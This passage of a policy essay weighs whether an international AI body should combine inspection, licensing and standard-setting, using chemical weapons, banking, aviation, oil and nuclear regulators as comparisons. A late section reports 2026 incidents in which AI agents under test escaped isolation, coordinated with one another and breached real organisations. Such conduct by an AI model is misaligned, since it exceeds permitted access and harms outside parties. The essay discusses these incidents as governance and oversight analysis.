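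On paper, the challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention is a stronger power than the IAEA has, but no country is known to have used it. The United States repeatedly accused Iran of violations without requesting an inspection, and Britain did not request one after the 2018 poisonings in Salisbury. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have demanded one in April 2018 instead of bombing Syria. Governments probably fear that an inspection that found nothing would clear the accused country, or that the country would demand an inspection in return.

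The OPCW's staff cannot open a case themselves and must wait for one government to accuse another. The IAEA, by contrast, itself requested a special inspection in North Korea. An AI inspectorate that had to wait for such an accusation might never use its access rights, even if they were excellent.

### Declared stockpiles and hidden ones

In July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of its chemical weapons, completing the verified destruction of all declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes. This was a major success for a disarmament treaty, although the original deadline was 2007. Inspectors did not need to write rules for this work because the permitted quantity was zero and would stay zero whatever advances chemistry made.

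Rules have worked less well without inspectors. Wasil and colleagues point out that the Biological Weapons Convention has no formal inspections, and that defectors, rather than the treaty's members, exposed the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme.

Syria shows what inspectors can and can't do when a government lies. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a nerve agent attack killed many people near Damascus, and declared 26 sites. The OPCW verified the destruction of the declared weapons but kept reporting that the declaration was incomplete. It also concluded that the Syrian armed forces had carried out several chemical attacks. In 2021 members suspended Syria's voting rights, the first time they had done this to any state.

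None of this uncovered the hidden stockpile. The breakthrough came after Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024 and its successors opened the country to inspectors. In May 2026 the OPCW announced the discovery of dozens of chemical bombs and rockets, and it suspects that Syria had about 100 undeclared sites, according to the Associated Press's *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council* records the destruction of 42 munitions in August.

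A power to write rules would not have opened the sites earlier or protected the inspectors from their latest problem, a budget shortfall. In November 2026 the OPCW was missing a quarter of its $91 million annual budget, mainly because the United States had not paid in full, and it planned to pause operations in December (The Times of Israel, *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*, 2026).

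### 826 days to list Novichok

On 4 March 2018 Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter were poisoned in Salisbury, England, with a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that Soviet scientists had reportedly developed. A second poisoning that summer killed a local woman, Dawn Sturgess. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility.

Using Novichoks as weapons was already illegal. But they were not on Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention, so a laboratory could work with them for permitted purposes without declaring the work or receiving inspectors. The schedules had not changed since 1997. *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (Kelle, 2022) traces how members changed them.

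Only a member state may propose a change, so the OPCW's Director-General could not start the process. In April 2018 Russia itself suggested that he prepare a draft. Kelle notes that those who called for him to do this did not fully appreciate that a country had to make a formal request. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands made one on 16 October.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article XV* has a relatively quick procedure for changes to its list of chemicals. The Executive Council has 90 days to make a recommendation, and members then have 90 days to object. If nobody does, the change takes effect 180 days after the Director-General notifies members of the approval. The Council backed one proposal in January 2019 and rejected a separate Russian one in February. In April Russia objected to the first proposal, so both had to wait for the annual conference of all members in November.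 Russia changed its position once the others accepted a revised version of its own proposal, according to the Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*. The new list came into force on 7 June 2020.

| Reason for the wait | Days |
|---|---|
| No country had made a formal proposal | 226 |
| Review by the Executive Council | 90 |
| Period for objections | 90 |
| Notice before the change took effect | 180 |
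| Extra delay after Russia's objection | 240 |
| Total from the attack | 826 |

The extra delay is counted from October 2019, when the list would have changed if no one had objected and the Director-General had notified members as soon as the 90 days ended. Russia could delay the decision but not veto it, which is better than the rule for amending the treaty itself, where a single negative vote blocks the change.

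For AI, 826 days would be a very long time. At the rate of progress Scher and colleagues assume, the computation needed for a given ability would fall to about a twelfth in that time. An inspectorate could spend two years checking training runs against a threshold that everybody knew was too high.

A faster procedure would not have solved everything. The OPCW's scientific advisers looked at Novichoks in 2011 but had no information that could confirm what they were, and a body with power over the list would have had the same difficulty. Even a list that is updated quickly will miss some new variants. Ten weeks after the new list took effect, somebody poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a related agent that combined features of several listed chemicals but was not itself listed.

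The inspectors know about other gaps that they cannot close. OPCW laboratories have found CS, a tear gas that police may use but that is banned as a method of warfare, in three sets of samples from the front line in Ukraine. Members do not have to accept regular inspections of their tear gas stocks, so the OPCW cannot verify what the stocks are for. The Director-General could only urge members to deal with the matter.

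The OPCW is an imperfect example of separate bodies. Governments approve its lists and its staff carry out inspections, but the same governments oversee the staff. They can also extend the staff's powers without amending the treaty. In June 2018, they voted to let the OPCW identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. Until then, it had mostly established only whether attacks there had happened.

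### One authority drafts, another supervises

The EU separates rule-writing from bank supervision more clearly. In November 2014 the ECB took over supervising the euro area's largest banks from national authorities, which many people thought had been too lenient with their own banks before the debt crisis. It now directly supervises just over 110 banks. It also grants and withdraws small banks' licences, based on proposals from the national authorities. Its inspectors work in teams with national staff, read loan files and test the models that banks use to measure risk.

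The EBA, founded in 2011, drafts technical standards on matters such as how banks calculate and report their capital. The European Commission adopts these as law, as it does with EASA's drafts. The EBA also issues guidelines, and supervisors must either follow them or explain why they don't.

The main reason for the division is that banking rules apply throughout the EU, while the ECB supervises banks mainly in countries that use the euro. If the ECB also wrote the standards, the countries outside its system would have to follow rules written by a supervisor they had not joined. Britain, then still an EU member, feared that the euro countries would write the rules for everybody. Since 2013 an EBA standard has therefore needed a majority among the countries outside the ECB's system as well as among those inside it. The ECB attends the EBA's board meetings without a vote.

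The ECB depends less on the rule-writers than the OPCW does. If its inspectors find that a bank faces a risk the general rules overlook, the ECB can order that bank to hold more capital. An AI inspectorate could have a similar power to impose extra conditions on a single company, such as Halden, while the standard-setters decided on a rule for all companies.

A supervisor's discretion can turn into rule-writing. In October 2017 the ECB proposed a timetable for banks to set money aside against bad loans. Lawyers for the European Parliament objected that the ECB was making general rules, which was the legislators' job. The ECB issued a softened version in March 2018 as an "expectation" for each bank. A year later, the EU passed its own law, with a longer timetable for unsecured loans, and the ECB had to revise its document to fit. For a while, banks faced two sets of demands, but the duplication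 also let the legislators correct the supervisor, which had acted first.

The gaps in responsibility were more serious. The ECB supervised the Latvian bank ABLV but had no power to investigate it for money laundering, which was the job of national authorities. In February 2018 the US Treasury accused ABLV of large-scale money laundering, depositors withdrew their funds, and the ECB declared the bank failing within two weeks.

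*EU efforts to fight money laundering in the banking sector* (European Court of Auditors, 2021) found that responsibilities were fragmented and coordination was poor. It also found written evidence of lobbying of European Banking Authority (EBA) panel members while they were considering whether a national supervisor had broken EU law. National supervisors hold the votes on the EBA's board, so the inspectors govern the body that is supposed to set and uphold their rules. In 2019 the board rejected a finding against the Danish and Estonian supervisors over the Danske Bank money-laundering scandal.

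The EU responded by creating an Anti-Money Laundering Authority in Frankfurt, which drafts technical standards and is due to supervise about forty of the riskiest financial firms directly from 2028. Legislators had tried separating the two functions and chose to combine them for this task. Nobody will be able to compare the results for several years.

The auditors found a similar weakness in the EBA's stress tests, which estimate how banks would cope with a recession. *EU-wide stress tests for banks* (2019) criticised the EBA for relying on national supervisors and the ECB to check the banks' figures, and for having too few staff to ensure that the results were reliable and comparable. A standard-setter without inspectors may not be able to tell whether its method works.

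There is better academic evidence on the ECB's supervision than on its separation from the EBA. In *Supranational Supervision* (2022), Haselmann, Singla and Vig compared how banks under the ECB and banks under national supervisors assessed loans to the same firms. The ECB made its banks hold more capital against these loans and treated banks more equally, but the banks' risk models became less informative and some risky lending moved to smaller banks. This supports moving inspection above national governments, but it does not show whether the ECB would have done better or worse if it had also written the standards.

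### The Basel Committee's reviews

Many of the EU's capital rules originate with the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which central bank governors set up in 1974 after the collapse of the German bank Herstatt. Its members are central banks and supervisors from 28 jurisdictions. It agrees minimum standards by consensus, but it has no legal authority and does not license banks.

Since 2012 the Committee has also reviewed whether members adopt its standards. Assessors from other countries compare a member's rules with the Basel text and publish a grade. Many members have corrected their rules during their reviews. But in 2014 the Committee graded the EU "materially non-compliant", its second-lowest grade, and the EU kept several of the offending rules without penalty. As with ICAO and the United States, a voluntary review had least effect on a member too important to exclude.

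Identical rules don't guarantee identical results either. In 2013 the Committee asked large banks to assess the same hypothetical loans. It found that differences in their methods could move a bank's reported capital ratio by up to two percentage points in either direction from a benchmark of 10 percent. The Committee could not have found this by reading the laws.

Keeping standard-setting separate from licensing and inspection has helped the Committee to exist. Governments that would not let foreign officials license or inspect their banks have been willing to negotiate standards with them for fifty years. But separation has also made adoption slow and uneven. Members agreed the last part of the post-crisis reforms in December 2017, and the EU began to apply most of it in January 2025. It postponed the part on trading risks because the United States had not finished its own version.

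### Why accreditation bodies may not certify

A company that wants to prove it meets a standard can pay a certification body to inspect it and issue a certificate. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) writes many of these standards but does not issue certificates. Accreditation bodies check the certifiers by reviewing their files and watching them at work.

An ISO standard for accreditation bodies, ISO/IEC 17011, forbids them to offer the certification, testing or inspection services that they accredit others to perform. A 2008 EU regulation also bars national accreditation bodies from competing with certifiers and requires them to operate on a not-for-profit basis.

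An accreditation body that sold certificates would be judging its own competitors. It could delay their approval, learn about their customers during audits and overlook faults in its own certification department. Even if the body behaved perfectly, a rival that failed an audit would have good reason to suspect the result. Under a similar rule, a certifier that has helped a company design its management system must wait at least two years before certifying that system, because otherwise it would be assessing its own work.

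Separating the bodies does not stop the inspected company from choosing and paying its certifier. In August 2012 RINA, the Italian society that had certified the *Erika*, certified a clothing factory in Karachi, Ali Enterprises, under SA8000, a standard for working conditions. A few weeks later a fire killed more than 250 people there, many of them trapped behind locked exits and barred windows. A Pakistani court later found that arsonists had started the fire, but the building should not have passed. RINA's accreditation came from an organisation that had been part of the standard's owner until 2007 and was separate by the time of the fire, but this separation did not ensure a competent inspection.

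### A firewall inside one body

An organisation can also separate its functions internally, as the ECB does. The ECB both sets interest rates and supervises banks, so it might be tempted to keep rates low to rescue a bank it had supervised badly. EU law therefore requires separate staff and reporting lines for the two tasks. A Supervisory Board prepares decisions about banks, though the Governing Council, which sets interest rates, can object to them.

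The European Court of Auditors examined this arrangement in *Single Supervisory Mechanism* (2016). It was concerned that the Supervisory Board did not control its own budget or staff, and that some departments served both functions without clear enough rules to prevent conflicts. The auditors did not show that interest rates had influenced a decision about a bank. Still, separation within one body is weak if the same leadership decides how many inspectors to hire and whom to promote.

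A combined AI body could avoid that mistake. Its members could set the inspectors' budget directly for several years at a time, and its rules could forbid licensing officials to edit an inspection report. These safeguards would probably remove most of the danger that inspectors go easy on a rule or a licence because colleagues produced it. They would work less well for accreditation, because the money from certificates would go to the same organisation whichever department earned it. They also can't accommodate countries that accept a standard but refuse inspectors. Those countries need a standard-setting body they can join without being inspected.

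Separate bodies need not be as slow as the OPCW's members were. If the Director-General had been able to propose Novichoks for the list, and to add them provisionally until members voted, the OPCW would have avoided most of the 826-day delay. Such a power would give inspectors a small share in rule-writing, much like the thirty-day emergency power in Scher and colleagues' draft, while governments kept the final decision.

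## Whether combined mandates weaken each function

The ECB keeps its interest-rate staff apart from its bank supervisors because one task might distort the other. That risk depends on which tasks an organisation combines. Most warnings about combined mandates are based on agencies that regulated an industry and also promoted it or collected money from it. A single AI body would mainly combine inspection, licensing and standard-setting, so an argument against mixing regulation with promotion may not apply to it.

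### A model of two competing tasks

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), Holmstrom and Milgrom studied what happens when one person has several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them. In one of their examples, teachers who are paid according to their pupils' test scores may spend less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests do not measure.

A simple version of their model fits an agency that collects royalties from oil companies and also inspects the companies' rigs. Let e₁ be its effort on royalties and e₂ its effort on inspections. For each unit of effort, the agency gets a reward of b₁ or b₂, such as a larger budget or praise from ministers. Its effort costs it

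*cost = ½(e₁² + e₂² + 2γe₁e₂)*

The number γ (gamma), which lies between −1 and 1, measures how the tasks affect each other. If γ is positive, work on one task makes the other harder, perhaps because staff are short of time or because closing an unsafe rig reduces royalties. If γ is negative, work on one makes the other easier.

The agency chooses the efforts that leave it with the most reward after costs. At that point, a little more effort on either task costs exactly as much as it earns:

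*b₁ = e₁ + γe₂*

*b₂ = e₂ + γe₁*

The second equation gives e₂ = b₂ − γe₁. Putting this into the first and solving for e₁ gives the effort on royalties, and the same steps give the effort on inspections:

*e₁ = (b₁ − γb₂) / (1 − γ²)*

*e₂ = (b₂ − γb₁) / (1 − γ²)*

Suppose the reward is 1 for collecting royalties and 0.5 for inspections, because nobody can count prevented accidents the way a finance ministry can count money.

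| γ | How the tasks interact | Effort on royalties | Effort on inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | They help each other | 1.43 | 1.07 |
| 0 | They do not interact | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | They get in each other's way | 0.95 | 0.12 |

These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured γ for a real regulator, but they show how uneven the damage can be. When γ rises from 0 to 0.4, effort on royalties falls by 5 percent and effort on inspections by 76 percent, and at 0.5 the agency stops inspecting altogether.

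Two separate agencies would each face only the demands of their own task, so their efforts would be 1 and 0.5 whatever the value of γ. Splitting the agency would quadruple inspections if γ were 0.4 and cut them by more than half if γ were −0.4. The dispute over combined mandates is largely about whether γ is positive or negative.

A government could also keep the agency whole and change the rewards. With γ at 0.4, raising the reward for inspections to 0.82 would bring effort on inspections back to 0.5, while effort on royalties would fall to 0.8. This works only if somebody can tell good inspections from bad ones. If nobody can, the government can only reduce the reward for collecting royalties. It would have to cut that reward to 0.2 to get the same effort on inspections, and the agency would then stop collecting royalties. Holmstrom and Milgrom similarly conclude that the harder it is to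 measure one task, the weaker the pay incentives should be for tasks that compete with it, and that a fixed wage is sometimes best.

People can disagree about the sign of γ even for the same two tasks. Carrigan, in *Structured to Fail?* (2017), describes a congressional hearing in March 2010 on whether the US Federal Reserve should go on supervising banks. Supporters of keeping that role, including Ben Bernanke and Paul Volcker, said that close contact with banks gave the Federal Reserve information it needed for monetary policy. Critics said that monetary policy left it too little attention for supervision, and feared the conflict of interest that the ECB's separate staff are meant to prevent. Both sides could be right, because two goals can conflict even when the work behind them overlaps. Congress left supervision with the Federal Reserve but moved consumer protection to a new bureau,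 which is formally part of the Federal Reserve but operates independently.

Among the three regulatory functions, γ is probably negative for at least inspection and standard-setting, because inspectors who read training code learn things that standard-setters need. It is more likely to be positive between inspecting a company and promoting it, since a serious finding can delay the product that the promoters want on sale.

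### Focus and measurement

Another argument for giving an agency a single mission is that having several weakens its officials' incentives, as Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole (1999) conclude in *The economics of career concerns, part II*. Future employers and politicians can judge officials by the agency's results. Those results reveal less about each official when the agency does five things instead of one, so officials have less to gain from working hard. Dewatripont and colleagues find the problem worse when outsiders do not know which missions the agency is really pursuing.

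This problem, unlike the conflict over oil royalties, could affect a body that only regulates. If Halden's model caused an accident, outsiders might not know whether to blame the standard, the licence or the inspection. Separate departments with named heads and published results would reduce this confusion, and Dewatripont and colleagues find that officials who specialise have stronger incentives.

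Biber (2009), in *Too Many Things to Do*, combines such ideas to predict that US agencies will do badly on a goal that is hard to measure and also interferes with one that is easier to measure. Having several goals is not enough to cause this, nor is having one that is hard to measure. Biber also argues that this can happen in an honest agency that industry has not captured.

One of Biber's examples suggests that separating functions would not remove every conflict between goals. The US Food and Drug Administration has to make sure that new drugs are safe and effective, but also make them available quickly, and both goals belong to licensing. An AI body that only handled licensing would face the same conflict between careful and prompt decisions, and applicants would notice delays long before anyone noticed mistakes.

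### Single-purpose and multiple-purpose regulators

The most direct statistical evidence on combined mandates comes from the United States. Between 2002 and 2008, the White House's Office of Management and Budget graded almost every federal programme. Carrigan (2012), in the dissertation that became his book, took the part of the grade that measured whether programmes achieved their goals and averaged it across 1,062 programmes in 144 agencies to get a score for each agency, giving more weight to programmes with larger budgets. He also used a survey that asked federal employees whether they knew how their work related to their agency's goals.

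| Type of agency | Number | Average score out of 100 | Staff who strongly agreed that they knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulates and does nothing else | 11 | 63.3 | 31.9% |
| Does not regulate | 95 | 56.2 | 32.3% |
| Regulates and has another purpose | 38 | 47.9 | 29.1% |

Agencies that mixed regulation with another purpose scored nine points lower than all the others taken together. The gap was about 9.5 points after Carrigan allowed for their budgets and political leanings, and it was almost the same when he compared agencies within the same government department. On these averages, mixed agencies scored about 24 percent lower than pure regulators and 15 percent lower than agencies that did not regulate. (A Cato Institute review of the book gives 32 and 17 percent, which is how much higher the other groups scored.)

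Running several kinds of programme did not usually lower an agency's score. Carrigan tested six other combinations, such as research with other work, and only agencies that combined direct public services with something else scored clearly lower. Something about regulation seems to make it hard to combine with other work.

But the mixed agencies' regulatory programmes scored about the same as their other programmes, averaging 49.0 and 48.2 respectively. This contradicts the common story in which a regulator neglects safety to help industry, and it seems to contradict Biber's prediction too. However, the averages could also be similar if some agencies neglected regulation and others neglected their other purpose. Staff uncertainty about goals explained only part of the low scores.

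These results call for caution, partly because only 11 agencies were pure regulators. The scores measured whether an agency met its official goals, not whether oil rigs or banks became safer. OMB also seems to have favoured conservative agencies. A difference in political leaning as large as that between the Departments of Labor and the Interior was associated with an 11-point difference in scores, more than the effect of mixing purposes. Carrigan's calculations adjust for this, but they compare different agencies rather than following the same agency before and after a merger or split. Congress may have given several purposes to agencies whose work was already difficult, which could also explain their lower scores.

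The most important limit for AI is that Carrigan counted an agency as mixed only if it had at least one regulatory programme and at least one that was not regulatory. An agency that only wrote rules, issued permits and inspected companies would count as a pure regulator. Carrigan therefore did not test whether combining these regulatory functions does harm. The high average for pure regulators does not suggest that it does, but he did not record how many of the three functions each of them had.

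In *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018), Carrigan later found that agencies with more programmes scored lower largely because they were more likely to have to both support and restrain the same people or companies. This is a more useful warning than a general one against many tasks. It also explains why promoting an industry conflicts with regulating it, while writing a rule need not conflict with checking compliance.

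### The offshore oil regulator before Deepwater Horizon

The Minerals Management Service (MMS) was the standard example of this conflict. US Interior Secretary James Watt created it in 1982, after an older agency had struggled to combine royalty collection with scientific work. MMS sold oil companies the right to drill offshore, regulated their drilling and collected what they owed the government. On 20 April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers. The well released about 4.9 million barrels of oil, according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011).

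A month after the Deepwater Horizon explosion, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar announced that the three missions of the Minerals Management Service (MMS) conflicted and that he would separate them. President Obama spoke of a "scandalously close relationship" between the agency and the oil companies. Carrigan's history of MMS suggests that this explanation of the agency's failures is too simple.

MMS had already separated some of its work. It collected revenue mainly from an office in Colorado, while most of its offshore staff dealt with the Gulf. Different people counted royalties and visited rigs, so royalty work is unlikely to have taken up the inspectors' time. This argument is weaker for leasing, because the staff who leased the seabed belonged to the same offshore programme as those who regulated drilling.

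Politicians also wanted more drilling. Congress nearly abolished MMS in the mid-1990s, then passed a law in 1995 that reduced royalties on deepwater oil. According to the Cato Institute's review, the agency's future came to depend on leasing more of the seabed and bringing in money. A regulator with no revenue role would still have faced a Congress that wanted more drilling. Carrigan argues that political and public preferences can determine an agency's priorities as much as its internal structure does.

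Some of the inspectors' failings had little to do with the agency's other tasks. In 2010 the Interior Department's inspector general reported that staff at an inspection office in Louisiana had accepted sports tickets and other gifts from oil companies, which could also happen in an agency that only inspects.

The combination may still have done harm. Carrigan concludes that multiple-purpose regulators generally do worse, but adds that joining conflicting goals can sometimes be better than dividing them. He supports this with a formal model in *Clarity or collaboration* (2017), in which the benefit comes from tasks that need coordination. If that model is right, splitting MMS could have made safety inspectors more focused but less informed about what the leasing staff had promised the companies.

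### Four regulators that lost a second purpose

Between them, the United States and Japan have tried four times to separate safety regulation from promoting the regulated industry or earning money from it. All four reforms followed an accident or years of criticism, so other things changed at the same time.

The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. After years of complaints that its rules were too weak, Congress split it in 1974. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over the regulatory staff and continued to write rules, license reactors and inspect them, while promotion and research went to a different agency. In March 1979, four years after the NRC opened, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. President Carter's commission on the accident found that some of the old promotional attitude had survived at the NRC,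 and that the NRC was so preoccupied with licensing plants that it had not given overall safety enough attention.

The FAA's reform changed much less. The law required the FAA to promote aviation as well as keep it safe. In May 1996 a ValuJet airliner crashed in Florida, killing all 110 people on board, and in October Congress removed much of the promotional wording. The legislators who agreed the final text said they wanted to address a public perception of conflict, not to change the FAA's organisation or functions. The law still required the FAA to encourage the development of civil aviation, and in 2009 Biber still listed it among agencies with conflicting goals. Flying in the United States became much safer over the following decade, but airlines also had better equipment and shared more safety data. The FAA's later failure over the 737 MAX shows that removing promotional wording from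 its mandate did not make it a strict enough regulator.

After the Deepwater Horizon spill, the Interior Department split up the Minerals Management Service. It moved revenue collection to a new office in October 2010, and a year later it gave leasing to the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management and safety to the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE). BSEE wrote safety rules, approved permits for individual wells and inspected rigs. Both bureaus still reported to the Secretary of the Interior, who was responsible for developing offshore oil. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that BSEE had made little progress in improving its investigations and enforcement. That year BSEE issued stricter rules on preventing blowouts, and in 2019, under a new president, it relaxed some of them.

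Japan's reform had the clearest results. Before the Fukushima accident, the nuclear regulator belonged to the economy ministry, which also promoted nuclear power. In September 2012 Japan replaced it with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, an independent commission attached to the environment ministry. Most of the new authority's staff came from the old regulator, and the government limited their return to ministries that promote nuclear power so that they would not have to please a future employer. The authority issued much stricter standards in 2013 and applied them to existing reactors. No reactor restarted under these standards until August 2015, and in November 2024 the authority rejected the restart of Tsuruga 2 because it could not rule out an active fault under the reactor. Its inspections improved more slowly. An IAEA expert team invited by Japan criticised them in 2016, and a reformed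 system began in 2020.

| Regulator | What it lost | What it kept | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear power, 1974 | Promotion and research | Rules, licences, inspections | Partial meltdown in 1979; an inquiry found too much attention to licensing |
| US aviation, 1996 | Some promotional wording in its law | Rules, certificates, inspections | Safer flying, for several reasons; later failure over the 737 MAX |
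| US offshore oil, 2010–11 | Revenue and leasing | Rules, well permits, inspections | Stricter rules, later relaxed; weak enforcement |
| Japanese nuclear power, 2012 | Its place in the ministry that promoted the industry | Rules, approvals, inspections | Much stricter standards; slower reform of inspections |

The government did not divide rule-writing, licensing and inspection among separate agencies in any of these cases. After Deepwater Horizon, the leasing bureau became responsible for approving companies' exploration plans, but the safety bureau kept all three functions. Politicians had every reason to blame the regulators' structure, and they blamed the combination of regulation with promotion or revenue collection. This is some evidence that they did not see the combination of regulatory functions as the problem, though they may just have followed the usual American and Japanese way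 of organising a regulator.

The results also show that separation alone does not make a regulator strict. As with ICAO's audits, accidents are too rare to show whether a reform worked. Japan's change is stronger evidence because the authority made many decisions about many reactors. But the accident had turned public opinion against nuclear power, and any regulator, wherever it sat in government, would have had to be stricter in 2013 than in 2010.

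### Alternatives to splitting an agency

Government Executive's *Are Mixed Missions Always Evil?* (2010) gives the usual argument against dividing an agency: two agencies with authority over the same territory may fight, while officials in one chain of command can work out compromises. Its example is the US tax authority, which has to help taxpayers as well as punish some of them. Congress kept the agency whole and gave it a strong national taxpayer advocate. An AI body could have a similar official, with the right to publish complaints that the rest of the organisation was ignoring safety findings.

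Biber describes stronger outside checks, in which one agency can comment publicly on another's decisions or block them. Under the US Endangered Species Act, for example, other agencies must consult the Fish and Wildlife Service so that their projects do not drive a species to extinction, and citizens can sue to enforce this requirement. A blocking power protects the neglected goal best but brings delay and lawsuits. An international AI body that could block national licensing decisions would in effect share the licensing function.

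### National interests in international organisations

Carrigan and Biber write about agencies of one government, whereas an international body answers to many governments, whose rivalry may matter more than the body's mix of tasks. In *Beyond Institutional Design*, Lall tested explanations for the performance of international organisations with what he describes as the first quantitative data set on the subject. He argues that the main obstacle to good performance is governments that use an organisation for narrow national interests at the expense of its wider objectives, rather than officials who pursue their own aims. Organisations that can set their own policies with less interference from governments perform better.

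His later book covers 54 institutions and, according to the University of Oxford, argues that this autonomy emerges when an institution forms strong alliances outside governments and carries out tasks discreetly. Causation could also run the other way, with governments leaving an institution alone because it already works well.

Lall attributes performance mainly to autonomy rather than the number of functions, so his work does not directly show whether a combined AI body would do worse. The two may be indirectly connected, since Dewatripont and colleagues predict that agencies with several missions get less autonomy. If governments treat international bodies the same way, they would probably watch one that could stop a company's training run more closely than one that only published standards. Interference meant to control its licensing might then spread to its inspections. A separate inspectorate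 would escape this only if governments cared less about its findings, which seems unlikely when those findings could lead to the refusal of a license.

### When licensing competes with inspection

The evidence is strongest against an organisation that must support and restrain the same companies. It is much weaker against combining the regulatory functions, because hardly anyone has measured the effects of that combination separately. The finding about the NRC's preoccupation with licensing is still a serious warning, because licensing took attention from the wider work of keeping reactors safe even though the NRC had no duty to promote nuclear power.

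The model of competing tasks explains how this can happen. An applicant such as Halden will complain about every month of delay, and anyone can count the licences issued and the time they take, but the dangers that a careful inspection would have found are hard to count. If licensing and inspection draw on the same few experts, γ may be positive between them even though each produces information that the other needs. Holmstrom and Milgrom advise giving easily measured tasks to one worker and hard-to-measure tasks to another. Within a combined body, this would mean inspectors who did not also have to meet licensing deadlines.

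A licensing body can also end up promoting the industry it licenses. If it is funded by licence fees, it gains when companies apply and grow, and the Seabed Authority will have a similar interest if it ever collects royalties. Members could avoid this by paying for the body themselves, or by having it charge the same fee whether it approves or refuses an application.

Belfield's plan, which has one agency both inspect AI and spread its benefits, comes closer to the combination that has worked badly. Much would depend on whom the agency helped. If it trained officials and provided computing power in countries without frontier developers, it would mostly support one group and restrain another, as long as it did not depend on the developers for what it gave away. If it helped the developers find new markets, its inspectors would be restraining the same companies their colleagues were trying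 to help.

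## What is different about AI

Most of the regulators in Carrigan's and Biber's studies oversee things like oil rigs, banks or medicines, where a good rule can last for years. Rules for frontier AI can go out of date within months. A handful of private companies build the models, anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy it, and experts still disagree about how to test one. Much of the evidence is also a trade secret. Each of these features affects the case for combining inspection, licensing and standard-setting in one body, some strengthening it and others weakening it. The accidents of 2026 happened during tests, which also affects when a licence would have to apply.

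### Accidents during testing

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with each other, and about 700 had joined the attack. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached real organisations during cybersecurity tests (Help Net Security, *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*, 2026). In September, Google disclosed that one of its Gemini models had entered the systems of three companies, also during a test (Soares, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026).

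Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* lists independent evaluation organisations among those that lost control of their agents. Handing the tests to outsiders would therefore not remove the danger of losing control, and it would add more sites to watch.

The developers were not always the first to know about an incident. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out only on 20 July that its own agents had probably done it. Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for technology, said in November that companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) also quotes her as saying that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press.

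A licence could apply at several points in a model's life, and the choice determines whether it could have prevented these accidents.

| Permission needed before | What the authority could know by then | Could it have prevented the 2026 accidents? |
|---|---|---|
| Training | A forecast of the model's abilities; the developer's security plans | Perhaps, but months before anyone set up the tests |
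| Risky tests | Results of simpler tests; the state of the test environment | Yes, if somebody checked the environment |
| Use inside the company | Results of the risky tests | No |
| Release | All of the developer's results | No |

Requiring a licence only for release could make such accidents more likely, because developers would have to run more tests of dangerous abilities to get it. The most useful licence would be one for testing. A company runs too many tests for officials to approve each one, so the licence would have to cover the test facility and set conditions for using it. Belfield compares approval for training runs to the approval that regulators already require for some high-risk biological experiments. The comparison fits testing even better, because the permit for a dangerous experiment usually depends on how well the laboratory can contain it.

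A licence for testing depends on inspection from its first day. A permit based on paperwork alone would not have stopped Anthropic's accident, because the company did not know about its own configuration error. An inspector who tested the internet connection could have found the error. But somebody can change a setting the day after a visit, so the authority would also need a monitor that raises an alarm when a sealed system starts sending data out.

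### A threshold that ages in two directions

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that this threshold is fixed while the computation used for frontier models has doubled about every six months. At that rate, the largest training runs grow sixteenfold in two years.

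Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the threshold to 10^26, which would keep the rule aimed at the few largest models. Scher and colleagues want their limit to fall as training methods improve. Each approach suits its own purpose, but a single number can't keep identifying both the newest models and the dangerous abilities.

To set both kinds of threshold, standard-setters need to know how much computation developers use and what models of each size can do. Only tests can show what the models can do, so the speed at which thresholds go out of date is a good reason to keep standard-setting close to inspection. It is a weaker reason to join either of them to licensing, because officials who decide on applications mainly need to know the current threshold. Whoever sets the threshold must also act much faster than the OPCW's members did with Novichoks. The AI Act lets the Commission change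 its threshold but includes no formula for updating it automatically.

### Ten companies and two countries

Belfield expects frontier regulation to concern only five to ten companies, each able to carry out a frontier training run once or twice a year. That makes at most about twenty runs a year worldwide, whereas the OPCW planned 200 industry inspections for 2025. The workload therefore does not justify dividing the functions among several bodies, as long as licensing covers only training and release.

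With so few developers, a general rule can resemble a decision about one company. If Halden's next model is the only one that would fall between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, the standard-setters know that raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 would exempt only Halden. The company will lobby them as hard as it would lobby a licensing official. A separate standard-setting body would help only if Halden had less influence there, and both bodies would probably hire experts who used to work for the same ten companies.

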